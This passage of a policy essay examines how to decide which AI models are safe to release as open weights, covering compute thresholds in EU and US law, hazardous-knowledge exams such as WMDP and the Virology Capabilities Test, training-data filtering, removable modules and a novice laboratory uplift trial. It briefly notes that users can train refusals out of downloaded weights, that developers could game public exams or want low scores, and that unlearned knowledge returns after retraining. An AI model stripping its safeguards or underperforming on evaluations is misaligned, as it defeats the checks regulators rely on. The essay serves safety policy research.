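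None of these duties forbids publishing weights, but the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. It could therefore stop a particular open release, but only if it acts before the developer uploads the weights. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

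Under a separate EU rule, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anyone who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

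Very few people who modify a model will cross the one-third threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, one-third of the training compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the whole model further on 100 million tokens, enough for many specialised adaptations, would take 6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^8, or 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission also expects few current modifications to reach it, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The rule spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but it also means that somebody who makes an open model more dangerous will almost never count as its provider.

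President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the US federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by that July the US had no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models, according to CFG.

State laws have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy, so developers who publish weights must also publish the report, but the law does not prohibit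 open release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows the same approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped an open release. The final version relies on disclosure instead.

| Rule | Compute line | Status | What crossing it triggers |
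|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | Applies; fines since August 2026 | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; fewer duties for open-source models |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, presumption | Applies; fines since August 2026 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security; no open-source exemption |
| EU, modified model | One-third of the original's compute | Commission guidance, not binding | The modifier becomes a provider |
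| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework from large companies |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B all fall below the US compute thresholds, and only Llama exceeds the EU's upper threshold. Llama is therefore subject to heavier legal duties than DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed it in DeepSeek's comparison.

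### Why lawmakers count compute anyway

The best argument for using compute is probably that it gives early notice. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and observe its effects only after release. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the AI Act's reasoning that training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Early notice is especially useful for open weights because the evaluations have to finish before the upload. A company that learns in March that its summer model will exceed the threshold has time to book a laboratory trial and hire outside testers.

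Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, as the Commission notes in its guidelines, so a regulator needs one threshold instead of two. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable one for now. A legislator who uses it doesn't have to predict which dangerous ability will appear first or write a separate test for each one.

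A developer would also find it hard to dispute a model's training compute. A model may score badly on a virology test because the developer asked the questions poorly or wanted a low score, but the developer cannot reduce the compute it has already used. Data centre operators could confirm the figure from their records. Without those records, an outsider may find a compute figure harder to verify than a test result, since anyone can repeat a test on published weights.

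When developers use similar methods and data, more training compute generally produces a more capable model. Compute is a much worse guide to capability when the methods differ, as they do between years and between companies.

### The line moves even when the number does not

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better architectures, data and training methods. This is usually called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that initially needs 10^25 FLOP will need 10^25 / *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

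| Years after the line was set | Compute needed at 3× a year | Compute needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The best-known estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the current rate at about 4×. The rate in the 6× column is therefore slightly above the top of the published interval.

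These rates are averages for general performance, and Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Nobody has shown that the training compute needed for a model to help with laboratory work or hacking falls at the same rate. It could fall more slowly if the relevant data are scarce, or faster if developers work hard on coding.

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and is legally required to do so when necessary. It made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*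 (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April it still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The EU's threshold can rise even as dangerous abilities take less compute to achieve, because the EU's test is relative. It covers models that match the most advanced ones, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind those each year. A threshold for open-weight release needs to track something closer to an absolute level of capability, since a model that can break into a badly defended hospital network remains dangerous when a better model appears. Unless defences improve, an open-weight compute threshold would have to fall by the amounts in the table.

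Lowering the threshold sixfold each year soon becomes impractical. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the level at which the EU normally considers a model general-purpose. A regulator would have to examine many small, harmless models to catch a few harmful ones. No single compute threshold can keep both the regulator's workload and the level of ability constant.

### Ability that the count misses

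Distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) is a more awkward problem because it can immediately put a very capable model far below the compute threshold. Heron, the hypothetical model in the opening section, passed the compute test this way, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the compute that the larger model used to generate the training examples would raise Heron's total only slightly. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, because the larger model isn't being trained at that point. If it had 200 billion active weights and generated a trillion tokens for Heron, that would add 2 × (200 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 13 per cent of Heron's original total.

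A rule could instead cover a student model based on the teacher model it was distilled from. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act did this for models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The approach is sensible, but a regulator would have to prove where the training data came from, and a developer that copied the answers of a competitor's model without permission has good reason not to disclose it.

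Reinforcement learning complicates compute thresholds because some computation adds more ability than the rest. In this method, a model attempts problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek used it as the main way to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek says the extra training took about 147,000 processor-hours, roughly 5 per cent of V3's total, yet the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 39 to 80 per cent. A compute rule would barely distinguish the two models. California's law counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so the developer can't leave reinforcement learning out of the total, but the law still gives every operation equal weight.

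Some of a model's ability depends on computation after training, which measures of training compute do not include. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts at the same problem. If it solves a hacking exercise in one attempt out of twenty, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one success 99 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts help most where the user can quickly tell a success from a failure, as in software. The developer of a hosted model can limit how long anyone runs it, but with open weights the only limit is the user's budget.

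A compute threshold that suits chatbots may be far too high for specialised models. The revoked American order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, twenty times the biological threshold, but it came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Its developers deliberately excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from the training data, which no compute rule would have required.

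The EU's rules for general-purpose models exclude most specialised models. In the Commission's examples, a model that only forecasts the weather or simulates physical systems falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, and so does one that only transcribes speech. A model that only generates DNA or protein sequences is presumably excluded too. Excluding weather models is reasonable, but biological models need their own threshold.

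### Use the count to choose what to test

Compute can still help to decide which models deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if regulators use compute thresholds at all, these work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and finds developers that may need more scrutiny. Toh and Jain (2026) take a similar view in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes tiers of access to AI. They argue that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" because the link between compute and capability changes over time. A model trained with a lot of compute would go in at least a certain tier, but one trained with less could still be placed there. They want tests of dangerous capabilities to be the main factor in deciding which models belong in the most restricted tier.

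A model that crosses the compute threshold should be evaluated, and the result should decide whether its weights are released. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a mediocre model could publish it after testing. The EU's procedure already works partly this way, since a developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced.

A compute threshold that only triggers testing can be set low. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Heron, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which all fall below 10^25. It would also mean more testing, some of it wasted. Even 10^24 will miss a small distilled model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it may consider evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. However, designation may well come after release. That may be soon enough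 for a hosted model, but a downloadable model that already has 10,000 business users cannot be recalled.

The filter therefore needs a few questions besides the compute figure, and the developer has to answer them before uploading the model. Did it train the model on the outputs of a model above the compute threshold? Did it train the model mainly on biological data, or use heavy reinforcement learning on security tasks? Does the model perform close to the best available? *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system by performance rather than compute, as one no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition would cover a high-performing model regardless of how efficiently it was trained. But because the definition is relative, it would stop covering models of a fixed ability once the leading models had improved, so it works better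 as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement.

Screening by compute is only as good as the evaluation it triggers, and the EU's official framework for evaluation is incomplete. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to the code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption of compliance as standards would. A regulator can be quite precise about when a developer must evaluate a model, but much less precise about what evaluation would be sufficient.

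### The cost of running and adapting the weights

The hardware needed to run a published model is a much lower barrier than the compute needed to train it. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour per processor and excluding earlier experiments and staff. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits comfortably on two servers with eight H100 processors each. Renting all sixteen at the same rate would cost about $5,400 a week, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the training run.

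Running DeepSeek-V3 takes little computation for its size because it uses only 37 billion of its weights for any given token, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may need them. Memory is therefore the main obstacle for somebody with a single machine. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one would halve the space the weights take up, usually with some loss of quality.

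Algorithmic progress also lowers this barrier. If developers increase training data in proportion to the number of weights, training compute grows with the square of a model's size. If the compute needed then falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years, and a model one-third as large can do the same work. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight H100s to run, or about $200,000 of processors at early-2025 prices. Its equivalent two years later would have 135 billion weights and could just fit on two H100s, for about $50,000. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the equivalent would have about 68 billion weights and could fit on one. Real models won't follow this rule exactly, and developers often train small models on more data than it assumes, which makes them even cheaper to run.

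Adapting a model takes more memory than running it but very little computation compared with the original training. In the example of 100 million tokens, the computation came to less than 0.001% of that used to train DeepSeek-V3. Toh and Jain add that whoever adapts a model can also compress it before uploading it again, which makes it cheaper to run.

Hardware requirements may keep some lone amateurs from running the largest models for a year or two, but they hardly restrain a criminal group with a few thousand dollars and won't restrain a state at all. A developer shouldn't treat a model as safer to publish because few people can run it at release, since the weights will still be circulating when the hardware becomes cheap.

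## Test what the model knows

Two models trained with the same compute can have very different knowledge. The easiest way to test this is with an exam, in which an examiner gives each model a fixed list of questions, usually without internet access, and compares its score with that of human specialists.

### Multiple-choice exams

*The WMDP Benchmark* is the best-known set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote the multiple-choice questions, which cover biology, chemistry and computer security and have four options each. Anyone can download the set, so the questions have to be harmless. They cover related knowledge that somebody working on a weapon would probably also have. For example, one biology question asks which type of gene-carrying virus works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary material for a student of gene therapy.

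Multiple-choice exams tend to overstate what a model knows. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent and knows a fraction *k* of the answers. If it guesses at random on the rest:

0.50 = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), so *k* ≈ 0.33.

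If it picks the longest answer on the rest:

0.50 = *k* + 0.46 × (1 − *k*), so *k* ≈ 0.07.

The same score could therefore mean that the model knows a third of the material or a fourteenth of it. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology exam. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. For the other, they kept 1,076 questions, hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own.

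### Questions from the laboratory bench

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and closer to practical work. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. After review, editing and trials on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. In many, the test-taker must work out why an experiment went wrong. The test leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

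When the test came out in 2025, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on the questions they had answered. eWeek reports a score of 38.6 per cent for the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, presumably on the 101 questions without images, since R1 can't read images.

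In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the VCT and three newer exams. GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the VCT, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier.

| Exam | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
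| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%; GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

The VCT's strict marking helps explain why experts average only 22 per cent. In its usual format, a test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. If each question had five statements and the test-taker judged each independently, someone who was right about 74 per cent of statements would get 0.74^5, or 22 per cent, of the questions right. Someone who was right about 85 per cent would get 44 per cent. So o3's score could be double the experts' even if it judged single statements only about eleven percentage points more accurately. The test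 still shows that the best models know more of this material than virologists do, but "twice the expert score" may overstate the gap.

The scores are also less precise than they look. SecureBio gives a margin of error of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which appears to cover only the variation between repeated runs. If the 322 questions are a random sample of those virologists might have asked, the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 5.5 points. For the 101 text questions alone, it is nearly 10 points. A rule that bars release at 50 per cent and permits it at 48 would depend on a difference smaller than the margin of error.

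### From a score to a danger

Completing an experiment takes much more than a correct answer to an expert's question. The expert who wrote the question had already noticed the problem, worked out which details mattered and described them in the right words. A beginner has to do all of that before the model can help, and may report only that nothing grew. Carrying out the advice then takes practised skill, about which Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

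The user must also recognise wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 still got 48 per cent of the VCT wrong. Suppose a project runs into five problems, and the model has a 0.52 probability of answering each correctly. A user who never notices a wrong answer solves all five with probability 0.52^5, or about 4 per cent. A second user notices 90 per cent of the wrong answers and asks again, with the same chance of a right answer each time. This user solves each problem with probability 0.52 / (1 − 0.48 × 0.9), or about 0.92, and all five with probability of about 64 per cent. The example is hypothetical and leaves out all physical work, but it shows that two users of the same model, with the same exam score, can have very different chances of success.

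This suggests that a high score should make rule-setters worry more about trained people than about amateurs. SecureBio reached a similar view after three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They judged that the model's refusals probably limit how much it helps novices, and they were more concerned that it could help experts with planning. Measuring how much help novices get requires trials with novices.

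A low score is more useful, provided the model answered as well as it could. SecureBio's results show how refusals can hide knowledge. A model that refuses 90 per cent of an exam and gets 70 per cent of the rest right has an overall score of 7 per cent. For an open-weight release, 70 per cent is the better estimate of what the model knows, because users can train the refusals away. But even that figure may be misleading, since the questions it answered were probably the less hazardous ones.

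Unlearning methods, which developers use to suppress knowledge in a finished model, raise a similar problem. Researchers usually check the result with WMDP, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does for two small models. A lower score is weak evidence by itself that the knowledge is gone, because the knowledge often returns after a little further training.

If a model scores at chance on an exam after its refusals are removed, and testers have tried and failed to bring the knowledge back, a rule-setter can conclude that the model cannot teach the examined material from memory. This largely rules out the danger of an amateur relying on the model alone. The result doesn't rule out danger from topics missing from the exam, or from a team that already has the facts and wants help with planning or software.

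### Why use an exam anyway

Building WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, but running the exam takes little computation and needs no laboratory or volunteers. Outsiders can repeat it once the weights are public, and a developer can run it every week during training to spot problems well before release.

The better argument for an exam is that it can measure knowledge that remains after users remove the safeguards. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a question about virology but leaves most of its knowledge of virology in place. Because a determined user can remove the refusals, a threshold based on knowledge better reflects what everyone who downloads the weights receives.

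Choosing the threshold score is harder. The experts' average is the obvious candidate, but nothing connects it to harm, and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were already public, passed it on the VCT in spring 2025. A threshold set there now would probably cover most strong open models, including many that add nothing new. Because WMDP's questions are public, a developer can also remove the exact facts they cover and leave the surrounding knowledge in the model. A regulator would therefore need a private set of questions and would have to replace them from time to time.

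### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model contains too much dangerous knowledge to release, its developer can train another one without the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the most thorough public test of this idea on language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying how much biology was in the training data.

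The filter first searched every document for words from a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. It flagged documents with at least two of these words, about 8 per cent of the main training data. The strict version discarded all of them. The milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restore the harmless ones. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

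| | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, stricter multiple choice (chance: 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, answers rated separately (chance: 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General tests, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the version without visible answer options, the filtered models showed essentially no knowledge of the tested material. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because the cleaned-up questions still contained some shortcuts. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

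The knowledge was also hard to put back. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the models resisted relearning the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Further training on harmless text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much retraining. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. They expect the main obstacle to be good training material, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise to assemble. Those requirements would stop an amateur but are unlikely to stop a state.

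Another reason for caution is that the filter and the exam share a source. The 24,453 papers behind the filter's word list include those used to write WMDP's biology questions. The models may therefore know less about the dangerous biology that WMDP covers than about dangerous biology in general. An exam written by other experts from other papers would settle this.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Models can learn from fragments, as when an early OpenAI model learned some French from sentences quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth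 of the compute. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost nothing noticeable elsewhere.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. If that trend holds for frontier models, filtering would work best where it is most needed, but the largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

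Specialised biology models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data, and that the developers of Evo 2 similarly excluded viral genomes. Other researchers have since trained Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability they recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the retrained model.

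### Modules that the developer can remove

Filtering denies the knowledge to everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. A developer who wants to serve them must train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, which AE Studio, a software company, developed with researchers at Anthropic.

One method adds small extra modules to the network's layers, one for each sensitive subject. When the training software processes a virology paper, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the network only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge then collects in the module. After training, the developer can switch the module on for approved customers and delete it from the published weights.

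Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in an 800-million-weight model. One training run matched the results of five separately filtered models. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When only half the training data carried a subject label, the modular model without a subject's module performed on that subject like an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. A filtered model performed like one 85 per cent of the way through, because it had learned from all the unlabelled papers.

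Sixty per cent is still far from ignorance. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, which would explain why removal worked better as the models grew to 5 billion weights. They haven't tried the method at frontier scale or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also measured how well the models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of what somebody could do with them.

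Separation also harms the model's performance in neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a related method by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and measures the damage to neighbouring subjects separately. An older version of the technique wasted so much computation that the finished model was about as good as a lightly filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

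In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei called modular training promising for open weights, but he still wants each model tested for safety before release. That seems right, since the evidence so far comes from small models and harmless stand-ins.

### What filtering cannot keep out

A filtered model can use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when shown a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, stopped models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards held when the testers both supplied the passage and retrained the model.

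O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model at all. This is fair when the person needs a single fact from one abstract, but less convincing when a capable model reads two hundred papers, finds where they disagree and explains the result to someone who could not have understood any of them.

A strong model might also work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that much of biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a model has to read because it can't deduce them. The company accepts that general reasoning may still fill the gaps and calls this an open question. SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 offer some evidence for both possibilities. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model reasoned its way to experiments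 that largely matched an unpublished study, but it could not have known the results. The models in the filtering experiments were too weak to try anything similar, so their failure to recover the missing knowledge is weak evidence of what a frontier model could do.

Computer security is the worst case for filtering. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. No filter could have removed information about those flaws from the training data, because nobody had written about them. The model found them by reading code and reasoning about how it might fail, as a good programmer does when fixing code. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Their security module learned from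 academic papers, so deleting it shows that a developer can remove knowledge of the hacking literature. It doesn't show whether a model that programs well would be much worse at hacking without that knowledge. For the same reason, a low score on WMDP's security questions is no reassurance about a model that writes excellent code.

### A filtered model with a search engine

Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers, so an exam without internet access tests the model under a restriction that the user can remove in minutes. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the opening section, retrains it on filtered data. The old Heron scored 76 per cent on the specialists' exam, above the threshold of 70. The new one scores 31 per cent from memory and 74 per cent with web search. The developer could therefore release the weights if the threshold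 applied to the score from memory, but not if it applied to the score with web search.

The score of 31 measures how well the filter worked. That is of some value, because a user now depends on sources outside the weights. Websites can take down a dangerous page and journals can decline to publish dangerous findings, whereas nobody can delete a fact from every downloaded copy of a model. The rule-setter can also use the score to judge what the model offers on material that is not online. But the score is a poor estimate of what the model can do with a search engine.

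The score of 74 comes closer to that, but it is no longer a test of knowledge. It depends on what the web contains and how well Heron reads, so nearly every capable model would pass the threshold as search and reading improve, whatever its developer had filtered out. To interpret the score, the rule-setter also needs to know how a person scores using the same search engine without Heron. If that person gets 70 per cent, Heron has added four points. If the person gets 20 per cent, Heron has added 54 points, and the filter has made little difference to the people the threshold was meant to stop.

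## Measure what people and agents achieve with the model

Uplift trials, like the one that compared novices using Heron with novices using internet search, measure what a model adds to people's work. For hacking, testers can let a software agent that uses the model attack a simulated network. Both kinds of test come closer to measuring harm than a compute figure or an exam score does, but they take more work to run and their results are easy to misread.

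### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer.

The organisers begin by choosing *participants* who resemble the people they are worried about. Active Site wanted novices, so it recruited 153 adults from around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological science, so they were still better prepared than the average member of the public.

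Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. A computer program then randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the *comparison group*. Without *random assignment*, the keenest users of AI would choose the models, and nobody could tell whether the models or the enthusiasm had made the difference. Both groups could search the web, read textbooks and forums, and watch videos. The group with models could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

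For safety, the participants worked on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. Their five exercises included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used unrelated materials across the exercises so that the results could not be combined into something hazardous. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included useless supplies. Participants could try the exercises as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

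The organisers also have to choose the main outcome in advance. With five exercises and several ways to score each, the group using the model will probably do better on at least one measure by luck. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core exercises, before the work started.

For the grading, two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the people who measured and analysed them didn't know who had used a model. The researchers lowered one pass mark after the laboratory work had finished because they had supplied too little material for the original mark, but they did so before learning who was in which group.

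### What 153 novices managed

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to complete it with models and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help.

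The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing exercise, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the exercises into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

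Assembling DNA went worse. Participants had to choose the right fragments and supplies, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. The group with models first requested materials sooner but was no better at requesting the correct ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the eighth week, people with models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without models had become more convinced that a model would have helped them.

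These results don't fully support either side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey needed evidence that novices with a model can complete the physical work, and 73 of 77 could not complete this sequence. The results don't fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account well either. Growing cells takes clean technique and a practised eye, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the comparison group taught themselves from the internet. In the DNA exercise, much of the trouble came from wrong written information, which better models could correct.

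### What the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when that effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the comparison group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish. Far fewer people finished, so there was little to compare.

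For two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the smallest gain that a trial detects with 80 per cent power is roughly:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

The 1.645 comes from the trial's one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ = 0.066 and *n* = 76, the solution is *p*₂ ≈ 0.20. A two-sided test, which also covers the possibility that the models lower the completion rate, replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and gives about 0.22. The exact test that suits such small counts raises each figure by a percentage point or two. Depending on the test, the models would therefore have had to raise the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to between 20 and 24 per cent, at least tripling it, for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

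Hong and colleagues make the same point using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the chance of finishing from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the chance of finishing to about 17 per cent, the trial would have had a 73 per cent chance of detecting it.

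The same formula gives the size of trial that a rule-setter would need, if 6.6 per cent of novices finish without a model:

| True completion rate with the model | Gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 points | About 810 |
| 13.2% | 6.6 points (double) | About 250 |
| 16.6% | 10 points | About 125 |
| 20% | 13.4 points (triple) | About 76 |

A finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with no uplift but also with some, and a confidence interval shows how much. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. A gain of more than ten points is unlikely, but the models could have doubled the completion rate.

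Hong and colleagues pooled all five exercises in a single statistical model and estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical exercise by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The pooled estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the group with access did slightly worse on it, because the calculation also uses results from the exercises where that group did better. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. It is still the best single estimate available, and it suggests a modest benefit.

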